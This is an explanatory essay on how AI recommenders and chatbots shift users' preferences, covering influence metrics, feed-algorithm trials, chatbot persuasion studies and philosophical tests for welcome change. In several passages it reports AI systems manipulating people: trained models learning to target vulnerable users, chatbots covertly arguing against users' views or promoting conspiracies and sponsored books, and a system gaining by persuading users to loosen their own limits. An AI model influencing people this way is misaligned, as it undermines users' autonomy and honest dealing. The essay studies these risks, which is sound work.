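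To detect the split, designers have to compare the full distributions of preferences with and without the system. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that people would have to move to turn one into the other. If the system moves people from 0 to +1 or −1, the distance is 1. If it moves them to +100 or −100, the distance is 100.

Even this comparison can miss large shifts. Suppose half of a platform's users would be at +1 and half at −1 without the system, and the system moves each of them to the opposite value. Every user has moved by 2, but the distribution is the same as it would have been without the system.

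Experiments generally can't rule this out, as Kallus (2022) shows in *What's the Harm?*, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. If half of users click under the old version of a product and half click under the new one, the change may have affected no one, or it may have made every clicker stop and every non-clicker start. Anywhere from 0 to 50% of users may have stopped clicking because of the change.

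Knowing more about the users narrows the range. Suppose half the users are younger and half are older, and that 90% of the younger users and 10% of the older ones click under each version. The share of a group that stopped clicking can't exceed the share that clicked under the old version or the share that doesn't click under the new one. The smaller of these is 10% in both groups, so at most 10% of all users stopped clicking because of the change.

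To limit what happens to individuals, designers would have to measure each person's distance from their own baseline first and take the average afterwards. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, use this order to measure a firm's ability to change the people who use its platform:

*performative power = the largest value, over the firm's possible actions, of the average over people of E[distance between the person's data now and under the action]*

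The data might be how long each viewer spends watching radical content. The same calculation would work for preferences if designers could measure them. To limit a single policy, they would compare it with the baseline instead of looking for the firm's most powerful action. Moving people from 0 to +1 or −1 would then count as 1, and swapping the people at +1 and −1 would count as 2.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering people, compared with fitting its predictions to existing data. The result assumes that small changes in people's data have only small effects on the firm's prediction errors. Where that assumption holds, a cap on how far a firm may move individuals would also weaken its incentive to move them.

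But designers can't calculate the average individual change from an experiment, for the reason Kallus gives. The Wasserstein distance is only the smallest average change that fits the data. In a simulator, they could calculate the average by running each simulated person twice with the same random events, but the result would be only as accurate as the simulator. Because an average can hide large changes in a few targeted people, protecting vulnerable people requires a limit for each person.

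### Distance is not speed

*Constructive Alignment* describes the ceiling for each step as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment. With a baseline of 0 and a ceiling of 1.5, a system could move someone from +1.5 to −1.5 and back, a change of 3 at every step. But a system that moved someone away from the baseline by 0.1 per step would have to stop after 15 steps.

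A limit on speed would have to compare changes between one step and the next:

*speed(t) = d(change in θ since the last step under the policy, change in θ since the last step under the baseline)*

This gives 3 for the swings and 0.1 for the gradual change. When the system moves someone from 5 to 8, the speed is 1.33 at every step. A speed limit alone would let small changes add up, as the stepwise baseline does, so designers would also need the ceiling on the gap. They would have to calculate the speed for each individual, because averaging preferences hides opposite movements here too.

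### What designers must know, and who sets the budget

Each approach requires designers to predict how people would change with and without the system, but in different amounts of detail.

| Approach | What designers have to estimate | What they have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Preferences with and without the system, and how much reward influence would bring | Baseline, distance, penalty weight |
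| Constrained real-time reward | The probability of every preference path, with and without the system | What counts as inaction |
| ParetoUD | Which versions of a person are reachable, and how each would rate every policy | What counts as inaction |
| Bounded influence, as written | Average preferences at each step, with and without the system | Baseline, distance, *B* and the ceiling |

The bounded-influence rule requires the least information, but only because it uses averages. Fixing the rule would require nearly as much information as constrained real-time reward does.

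ParetoUD is probably the most demanding. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning what a person would want after changing by asking people who are already like that. For example, designers could ask conspiracy theorists what Bob would want if he became one. This assumes that people in the same state of mind give the same ratings and change in the same ways. It wouldn't work for a version of a person that only a new AI system could produce, because there would be nobody like that to ask.

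A penalty on influence is much like a tax on pollution, while a budget is much like a cap. Designers can set the size of the penalty without knowing how much influence the system will still have. A budget lets them limit that influence directly, but they don't know how much reward the limit gives up. A system trained on engagement would probably use its whole budget on whichever changes raised engagement the most, so a small budget doesn't guarantee that the changes will be harmless.

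A hard limit also depends on the accuracy of the user model designers check it with. If the model underestimates harm, as the learned model did in the 2022 simulation, training could favour policies that break the limit undetected.

*Constructive Alignment* leaves *B*, the ceiling and the baseline open, and treats each choice as partly a value judgement. It recommends stricter requirements for systems with more influence, but doesn't say who should set them. Platforms have the data to choose a budget, but also a commercial reason to choose a large one. A regulator would be more independent, but would need access to the platform's data and a say in how it measures preferences. Otherwise, a platform could change its scale from 0–10 to 0–1, which would shrink every gap to a tenth and let the same *B* allow ten times as much influence. A regulator would also have to decide whether each system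 gets a full budget when one person uses five of them.

Users could set their own limits on how far a system may change their preferences, perhaps allowing more change in cooking than in politics. But a system could then gain by persuading users to raise their limits, and users whose preferences it had already changed would presumably agree. Designers would have to bar the system from influencing those limits.

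## Measuring induced change in real people

A penalty on induced change requires an estimate of what people would have preferred without the system. In a simulation, researchers can run the same user twice, with and without the system. The closest equivalent for real people is a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to the system or an alternative and later compare the two groups' preferences.

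### What a comparison group provides

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, including in ways nobody has measured. Elections, seasons and age then affect both groups. The comparison group's later average therefore estimates where the other group would have ended up without the system:

*estimated induced shift = average with the system − average without it*

Suppose interest in politics averages 5 in both groups. Two months into an election campaign, it averages 7 in the group with a recommender and 6.5 in the group without one. A before-and-after comparison would give an estimated effect of 2 points for the recommender, but the trial gives half a point.

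Researchers usually report such differences in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary from person to person. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, and a shift of 0.36 moves them to about the 64th.

Most trials of recommenders compare them with a chronological feed, so they estimate how preferences would evolve naturally only if that feed is an acceptable stand-in for inaction. But a chronological feed also favors some kinds of content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that Twitter's chronological timeline was much more dominated by news outlets than its engagement-based one, and more open to spam.

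### Twitter users who never had a ranked feed

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on a chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a 4% sample of the other accounts. People in the chronological group had never had a personalized home timeline, so the group provides unusually good evidence of what happens without one.

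The researchers measured how many people in each group saw posts by politicians between April and August 2020. If 10% of the chronological group and 15% of the personalized group saw a party's posts, the amplification would be 50%. In Britain, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Canada, it was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. Ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left in six of the seven countries studied. It generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, which is some evidence against the idea that such algorithms favour political extremes.

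These figures describe what people saw. The study didn't measure their opinions, so we can't tell from it whether four years without ranking left the chronological group with different preferences.

People in the comparison group also saw posts shared by users of the algorithm. Huszár and colleagues therefore expect the difference between the groups to underestimate the algorithm's effect. Suppose interest in a topic would average 4 if nobody had a ranked feed and 8 if everyone did. If posts shared by other users raise the comparison group's average to 5, the trial finds an effect of 3, when the full effect is 4. A trial that withholds a system from a few people estimates what they would be like without it while others still use it. To estimate what people would be like if nobody used it, a platform would have to withhold it from whole communities that have little contact with others.

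Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm kept changing, partly because of the experiment. A long trial like this measures the combined effect of many versions, while a penalty has to be based on the effect of one particular policy.

### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) measured opinions in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. During the 2020 US election, they moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months.

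The change substantially reduced the time people spent on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. But the researchers found no significant change in polarization, other key attitudes or political knowledge. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources didn't change political attitudes either.

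The experiment removed algorithmic ranking from people who already had it, so it could detect an effect that fades within three months of removal, but not one that lasts. Even so, many people took the results as evidence that feed algorithms have little influence on opinion.

### Twenty-three minutes of slanted recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite change by making recommendations more one-sided. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on a site that looked like YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

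In the first three experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more from real YouTube recommendations that the researchers rearranged. After each video, a "balanced" system offered two videos from each side, while a "slanted" one offered three that agreed with the last video and one that didn't. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Participants watched for about 23 minutes on average and answered questions about the policy a week before watching and again immediately afterwards.

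The slanted system raised the share of liberal videos in what liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 for conservatives. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most effects were indistinguishable from zero. Both exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

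This contrast shows why any method that infers preferences from clicks needs to correct for what is on offer, as the choice rule in the 2022 simulation does. Someone choosing at random would have watched about 12 percentage points more videos from the starting side under the slanted system, because it offered more of them. A platform that measured preference by the share of videos watched would have recorded a shift that large in people whose preferences hadn't changed.

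In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Increasing extremity had no detectable effect on opinions about the minimum wage. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, so the survey could detect persuasion.

The first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale. That is precise for a single session, but a penalty counts influence accumulated over years. If each session moved someone by 0.01, fifty sessions would move them halfway across the scale if the effects accumulated, but hardly at all if each effect faded before the next session. A single-session trial can't distinguish these cases, and it could also miss a small, susceptible group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

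Larger samples would help, but halving the smallest detectable effect takes about four times as many people. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough participants for sessions of this length and suspect they were near the limit of what survey companies can supply. A platform could run a much larger trial on its own users.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching users' feed algorithm on and switching it off in the same study. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The researchers recruited active American users, 76% of whom were using the algorithmic feed, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the final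 survey.

| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | no significant effect | no significant effect |

The effects are in standard deviations, and each column compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and kept it. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

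Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse these effects. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, since the group that tested switching it off was three times as large.

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow them, so the activists' posts appeared in their chronological feeds too. People who switched the algorithm off kept following those accounts. The researchers examined the chronological feeds that people who had switched to the algorithm saw, or would have seen. Posts by conservative accounts made up 9 percentage points more of those feeds than of the feeds of people who had never switched, an increase of 60%.

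Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a feed when they joined, then randomly switch some of them later.

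### Why removal doesn't recover the natural path

Removing a system stops its future influence but leaves its past effects in place. These include the accounts someone follows and, presumably, the habits, friendships and opinions they formed while using it.

The earlier example of a move from 5 to 8 shows how misleading a removal trial can be. Suppose the person stays at 8 while the system runs. If a researcher removes the system after step 3 and the natural decline of a third of a point per step resumes, the person will be at 7 by step 6. On the natural path, they would be at 3 by then.

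| At step 6 | Interest |
|---|---|
| System throughout | 8 |
| System removed after step 3 | 7 |
| Never had the system | 3 |

The removal trial finds an effect of 1 point, although the system has moved the person 5 points from their natural path. Both numbers are correct, because the trial estimates only what would happen if the system did nothing *from now on*, taking its past influence as given. This comparison is close to the stepwise baseline and has the same weakness.

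Deactivating a social media account cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the feed algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why deactivation can have political effects when changing the feed does not. They cite an earlier experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization.

Correcting people may also reverse a change that persists after the model is removed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model was instructed to argue either for or against the theory. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and later corrections reversed the rise. But correction is a further intervention, and a platform that only switched off the model would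 have no reason to expect belief to return to where it started.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Chatbots can influence people by arguing with them, as well as by choosing what they see. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations. But researchers in such experiments assign people to a persuasive conversation. Ordinary users mostly open a chatbot for other reasons, so a system that gradually changed their preferences would have to do so during those other conversations.

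In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

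| | Shift in standard deviations | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong persuasion found in studies hasn't appeared in the real world. The eight-week trial is much better evidence for this than a lack of visible cases, because a shift of 1 percentage point would be almost impossible to notice without a comparison group.

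The groups differed in how much argument they encountered as well as in secrecy, so the trial doesn't show that secrecy makes persuasion ten times weaker. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. If only one user in ten ever raised the topic, and those who did responded as strongly as people in the open conversation, the average shift would be 0.036, almost exactly what the trial found. The average would be the same if everyone heard the arguments and responded a tenth as strongly.

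Other experiments suggest that the amount of argument matters more than whether people know about the attempt to persuade them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling participants that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy belief didn't detectably weaken the AI's effect. Removing its instruction to persuade didn't either, when it could still present facts and counterarguments. The effect was much weaker when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise trace AI's advantage to how quickly it provides large amounts of information, which a chatbot has few chances to do if it must wait for a topic to come up.

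Covert influence can be much stronger when someone asks for a recommendation. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose a book using a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot made people nearly three times as likely to choose a sponsored book. Here every user received the message, and few people have a settled preference among many unfamiliar books. But choosing a sponsored book once doesn't show that someone's taste in books has changed.

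### What this means for penalizing gradual influence

The eight-week result makes gradual, covert influence on political views look less urgent than many people feared, at least when a chatbot has to wait for the topic to come up. It doesn't set an upper limit on what a trained system could do. The chatbot followed an instruction to argue for a position its user rejected. A system trained on user feedback could instead learn which users are easy to influence and which topics to raise, as the language models trained by Williams and Carroll learned to target vulnerable users. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend using an assistant. At the same rate, the shift would reach about 0.22 standard deviations in a year, though the trial gives no evidence that it would keep growing.

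Small shifts are also expensive to measure. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

*people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (shift in standard deviations)²*

which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% threshold. A shift of 0.36 takes about 125 people per group, and one of 0.034 takes about 14,000. Adjusting for people's earlier answers can reduce these numbers a lot. Even so, a developer would need large trials to train a system with a penalty on shifts this small, and would have to repeat them whenever the system changed substantially.

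A penalty proportional to the size of the shift would also be about ten times as large for the open conversation as for eight weeks of covert argument, and a squared penalty would be more than a hundred times as large. Yet most people would probably object more to the covert campaign. If secrecy is the main objection, designers can prohibit it and test whether a chatbot pushes an undisclosed position, without detecting any change in its users. A penalty on preference change is more useful against influence that nobody intended, because there may be no hidden instruction to find.

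### Attitudes and clicks as stand-ins for preferences

These trials mostly measured political attitudes or behaviour, which are only stand-ins for preferences, and the choice of measure can determine whether researchers find an effect. In the YouTube-style experiments, what people watched changed, but their attitudes barely did. On X, opinions about current events changed, but partisanship didn't. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X study works, suggests that political identity may take much longer to shift than a trial of several weeks.

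A survey that asks only which side someone is on can also miss a change in how sure they are. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, and found no evidence that such conversations could increase it. Someone who still supports a policy but has become much less sure of it may give the same answer as before. This change matters for a penalty because a person with weaker convictions may be easier to sway later.

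The results also don't convert easily into the quantities that a penalty uses. A designer can't work out from a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in political opinion how much more someone now values a given post, which the penalty tested in 2022 requires. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to one of two systems and later ask both groups to choose from an identical set of items. Any difference in their average choices would then reflect a change in the people rather than in what was on offer.

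### Which baselines researchers can estimate today

Trials can already estimate several of the baselines that designers might choose, but almost always as averages.

| Baseline | Average for a population | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Survey people when they join | Survey the person, with some error |
| The existing system | Give an update to a random group | Prediction only |
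| Inaction from now on | Switch the system off for a random group | Prediction only |
| Natural path since joining | Keep a random group of new users off the system from the start | Prediction only |
| A human counterpart | Randomly assign some people to a human | Prediction only |
| A world without the system | Rough estimate from withholding it from whole communities | Prediction only |
| A fully informed user | No known method | No known method |

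Twitter's 1% group shows that a platform can keep people off a ranking system for years. Regular surveys of such a group would give the best available estimate of how preferences evolve naturally, although the system's users would still influence people in the group, which would make the system's effect look smaller than it is. A platform has to set up the group before it introduces the system. Otherwise it can recruit only people who have already used the system, and it will estimate how their preferences evolve once the system stops acting on them, rather than how they would have evolved without it.

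We can learn very little about individuals from averages. If opinions follow a bell curve and the algorithm shifts everyone by 0.12 standard deviations, a random person from the algorithm group has only a 53% chance of being more conservative than a random person from the comparison group. Medical researchers sometimes estimate a treatment's effect on a single patient by starting and stopping it several times. That works only if the effect wears off between rounds, and on X the effect of the algorithm apparently lasted.

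A penalty for each user therefore has to rely on a model that predicts what that person would have wanted without the system. A comparison group can show whether these predictions are right on average. If the model predicts an average interest of 4 and the comparison group averages 3, the model's baseline is one point too high. But a model that is 3 points too high for half the users and 3 points too low for the other half would pass this check. Checking smaller groups, such as new users or people with a history of gambling, would reveal some of these errors if each group is large enough to measure.

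## Changes that people may welcome

A penalty on every preference change that an AI system causes also applies to good teaching, therapy and help with breaking a habit. Designers could exempt such changes, but they would need a test for which changes qualify.

### A nudge off the couch

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can leave her tired or nudge her to work out, which would energize her. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even when she is tired in the future and doesn't want it to.

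Carroll and colleagues gave the tired and energized Diana the same ratings, −100 and +100, as the original and altered Bob. The equal-weight penalty that protects Bob from conspiracy content therefore also leaves Diana tired.

The pair supports a general argument:

1. A rule that considers only a case's formal structure (the possible states, the actions, their effects and the ratings) must treat two cases with the same structure alike.
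2. Bob's case and Diana's have the same structure.
3. The system should leave Bob alone and should nudge Diana.
4. So any such rule gets at least one of the two cases wrong.

The first premise is true by definition and the second by construction. The third is a moral judgement, and Carroll and colleagues are cautious about it, since Diana may be right to want some peace. But rejecting that judgement in Diana's case isn't enough to defend the rule, because the argument needs only one pair of cases that have the same structure but differ in acceptability. The same numbers could describe a chatbot that talks someone into joining a cult and one that talks someone into leaving.

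Designers could choose a different objective for each product if they knew which case applied. A social media feed may influence someone's hobbies, travel plans and party politics in the same hour, so choosing one objective for the whole feed won't work.

### Would a richer model tell them apart?

An obvious reply is that the model leaves out whether the person asked for the change. Suppose Diana installed the trainer because she wanted to get fit, while Bob never asked anyone to change his views. If the model included this difference, the two cases would no longer have the same structure. *Constructive Alignment* offers another way to separate them, by dividing preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A nudge frustrates Diana's short-term want but serves her goal.

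The reply is correct about this pair, but a richer model might also record that Diana gets her nudges in the evening and Bob gets his videos in the morning. Designers still have to decide which differences matter, such as whether someone made a request, and which don't, such as the time of day. The system also has to learn the extra facts, and Carroll and colleagues think current methods could plausibly learn nearly identical ratings for cases that people judge in opposite ways.

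So the reply replaces the original problem with that of deciding which facts should exempt a change from the penalty. The main candidates are whether the person permitted the change, whether they later approved of it, whether their new beliefs are true, and how the change happened.

### Permission given beforehand

Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, about what one's preferences should be, from "preference-change preferences", about how they form. Someone may want to lose a racist instinct without wanting a chatbot to remove it by hidden suggestion. Franklin and colleagues also separate permissible change from manipulation, and cite the view that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Under this approach, a change is exempt from the penalty if the person wanted it and accepted the method.

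Diana's trainer qualifies if she asked for nudges before she got tired. But permission shouldn't settle every case. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Diana vaguely wishes she were sportier but has a fever tonight, the trainer should leave her alone.

Knowing what to do is harder when people change their minds. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) distinguishes wishes that depend on our continuing to have them from personal ideals that don't. Many people want to be married in the future only if they still want it then. But someone can want to be honest and healthy in the future even if they no longer care about honesty or health by then. Alice seems to have expressed this kind of ideal when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant could ask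 her at the outset whether the instruction should still apply if she changes her mind, and for how long.

Some people give permission for changes they can't foresee. Derek would gladly let his assistant make him a poet, and he would hate the result. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this problem affects many of life's biggest decisions, because people can't know in advance what an experience such as parenthood will be like or how it will change their values. Diana has presumably exercised before, so her permission is better informed than Derek's.

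Other people would never give permission for a change that might help them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed "adaptive preferences", which people form without intending to, as when they stop wanting something they can't have. A girl whose teachers and relatives have put her off engineering may not want a careers chatbot to raise the subject. If the chatbot needs her permission to raise it, the test helps preserve the effects of their discouragement.

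Adaptation isn't always bad. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has adapted too, and few people would want a chatbot to make the runner long to run again. When the missing option can be restored, designers can restore it and see whether the preference changes. If the girl spends a week in an engineering workshop and still isn't interested, her lack of interest probably doesn't depend on having been kept away from engineering.

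### Approval given afterwards

A second test is whether people are glad of the change once it has happened. Pettigrew (2022) examines a version of this test in *Nudging for changing selves*. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed it for government nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. A nudge passes if the person would approve of it afterwards, given plenty of time and evidence and no irrational biases. Pettigrew adds that we should ask whether people are glad *they were nudged*, since they can like the result and still resent the method.

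*Constructive Alignment* formalizes a similar idea as reflective endorsement:

*D(everything that happened; final preferences) ≤ ε*

Here *D* measures how strongly the person, judging by their final preferences, would have preferred some readily available alternative, and ε is the amount of regret that designers tolerate. The rule correctly stops the assistant from making Derek a poet. But it permits the conspiracy content, because the altered Bob is delighted with it. Paul and Sunstein raised this problem for the original test, noting that a nudge can create the values by which the person later approves of it.

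*Constructive Alignment* makes reflective endorsement one of five conditions, so a system that manipulated a user into approving of a change would still have to stay within the limit on influence. However, an extra condition can only forbid more policies, so it cannot exempt a welcome change. To do that, the user's approval would have to remove a penalty that the system otherwise faces, and then the most thorough manipulation would be the least likely to be penalized.

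The rule also measures regret without considering how good the person's life is. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and will prefer being married if they don't. The 2007 paper gives ratings for a case of this kind:

| | Rating of married life | Rating of unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
| If the person marries | −2 | 0 |
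| If the person stays unmarried | 8 | 6 |

The regret is 2 either way, so reflective endorsement either forbids both lives or permits both. Bykvist's answer is to judge a life by how the person feels about it while leading it. This person would dislike being married and like being unmarried, so the unmarried life is better for them, even though they would spend it wishing they were married.

The same principle seems to favour the conspiracy content in Bob's case, since he rates his life as a conspiracy theorist highly while leading it. Bykvist avoids this kind of result by assuming that all the preferences in the model are already rational, autonomous and authentic. This assumption is reasonable in a theory of well-being, but a designer who could make it would already know which changes to exempt from the penalty.

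### Asking before and after

A natural repair is to require approval both before and after the change. Pettigrew shows that this can fail too, using an example of someone deciding whether to adopt a child:

| | Rating of child-free life | Rating of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |

This person prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards adoption passes and would also satisfy ParetoUD. But they end up with a life they rate at 12, when they could have kept one they rate at 120.

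Pettigrew's solution treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, an idea also set out in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*. When someone makes a decision, they should take a weighted average of how these selves rate each outcome. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter, adopting scores

*¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99*

while staying child-free scores 120, because in that case the person's ratings don't change. A nudge is legitimate only if these averages favour it both before and after the change, so this one fails.

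The weights could also distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Let *w* be the weight on the later self. Judged beforehand, the influence scores −100(1 − *w*) + 100*w* in both cases, which is higher than the score of 0 for inaction only if *w* is above 50%. Bob might give a conspiracy-theorist self a weight of 25%, for a score of −50. Diana might recognize herself in the energized Diana and give her a weight of 60%, for a score of +20. On Pettigrew's account, Bob could give his later self no weight if he found its values morally abhorrent.

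But stronger feelings also have more effect on an average. If the system made Bob so fanatical that he rated the content at 400, that rating would need only a quarter of the weight to bring the score to +25. A system that could choose how strongly people felt after a change could get many changes to pass this test.

The weights are also hard to find. Pettigrew suggests inferring them from what people say and how they have chosen before, but admits that many people have never decided how much they care about their future selves, even when saving for a pension. Carroll and colleagues consider the theory a significant step forward, but worry that people who reassess their weights at every decision could make inconsistent plans. They also suspect the theory of double counting, since Bob's original rating may already reflect how little he values becoming a happy conspiracy theorist.

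They report that Paul didn't find the theory convincing. If Paul is right about what people can know, the person deciding whether to adopt can't reliably fill in the second row of the table. An AI system with data on thousands of parents could estimate the average, but that wouldn't tell this person whether they would be among the unhappy ones.

### Change through true beliefs

Another approach is to exempt changes that come from learning the truth. *Constructive Alignment* calls its version epistemic integrity:

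*expected error at the next step ≤ error now, for every belief that shapes preferences*

The rule covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements. At minimum, a system mustn't make such errors worse, and it may help to correct them. In earlier research by the same team, students based some of their educational preferences on inaccurate folk theories, and correcting those theories changed what the students wanted.

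This test distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's without requiring anyone's permission. False conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while the trainer can get Diana to exercise without telling her anything false.

The rule's main weakness is that a chatbot can follow it and still mislead people by correcting only some of their errors. Suppose a policy's costs and benefits are both 10 on the same scale. A voter overestimates both at 14, so is neutral about the policy. A chatbot corrects the estimate of the benefits but doesn't mention the costs. The voter now believes that the costs are 14 and the benefits are 10, and opposes the policy. Neither estimate has become less accurate and one has improved, so the chatbot has followed the rule. If it had corrected both errors, the voter would have stayed neutral. Designers would need a further rule against one-sided correction, such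 as one that checks whether the voter's estimate of the net benefit has become less accurate.

Some influence doesn't involve beliefs. A betting app can use sounds, lights and free credits to strengthen a user's urge to gamble, even if the user knows the exact odds. The rule can also be too strict for teaching, where simplification is often useful. A chemistry tutor who starts by saying that electrons circle the nucleus like planets gives pupils a false belief, even if that belief prepares them for a better account.

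### A legitimate process

The last test is based only on how a change came about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that people's values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's criterion that subliminal influence is wrong because people who are unaware of it can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. Learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable. Another criterion might be whether the person could have slowed or stopped the change.

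Both criteria have awkward exceptions. A child who comes to love reading through bedtime stories doesn't know why, but few parents would call that change illegitimate. A man who chooses to have an app block betting sites for six months, with no way to override it, passes the test of prior permission but fails a strict test of process because he can't stop the blocking. Someone who knowingly seeks out a radical preacher's videos every night may fully pass the process test, no matter how alarming the result.

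### Building an exemption into the penalty

The tests differ greatly in what a system would have to know.

| Test | What the system must know | Use in a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | What the person authorized, how strongly they want it, for how long, and whether the system influenced the request | Practical for changes people can name in advance |
| Later approval | The person's final preferences, and how they would judge the available alternatives | Risky as an exemption, but useful as an extra restriction |
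| Weighted approval before and after | How each version of the person rates each outcome, and the weight they give to each version | Rough estimates at best |
| True beliefs | Which beliefs shape a preference, what the person believes now, and what the evidence supports | Practical where the facts are well established |
| Legitimate process | Who started the change, what the system disclosed, and how easily the person could stop | Partly practical, since much of this is in the system's own records |

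Prior permission is the easiest to turn into a formula. Suppose Diana's liking for exercise is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and she authorizes the trainer to raise it as far as 6. The penalty applies only to movement outside that range. Raising it to 5 incurs no penalty, and raising it to 8 is penalized as a change of 2 points. If she also becomes preoccupied with her weight, the penalty applies to that whole change, because she didn't authorize it.

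However, a trainer that earns more reward from keener users will use the whole range, just as it would use all of an influence budget. It will push Diana's interest to 6 even if 4 would suit her better, by whichever method works best. Permission therefore needs conditions on the method, which the tests of truth and process can supply. The trainer may raise her interest within the range, but only openly, without false claims, and with an easy way to stop. This combination would exempt Diana's trainer but not Bob's conspiracy videos. It would still penalize a careers chatbot for encouraging the girl who was put off engineering, because she never asked it to.

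## Whether the penalty locks in present values

A penalty that deters a careers chatbot from encouraging the girl also helps preserve the preferences she got from her teachers and relatives. If every AI system worked this way, the penalties might keep a whole society close to its present values. Writers on the long-term future call the extreme version of this outcome value lock-in.

### Two kinds of lock-in

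William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools and sets. *What is lock in* summarizes MacAskill's definition of lock-in as an ideology, a set of ideologies or a value system taking control of part or all of the world and persisting for an extremely long time. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, focuses on the bad cases and writes that losing humanity's potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", such as extinction or a dystopia from which civilization can't recover.

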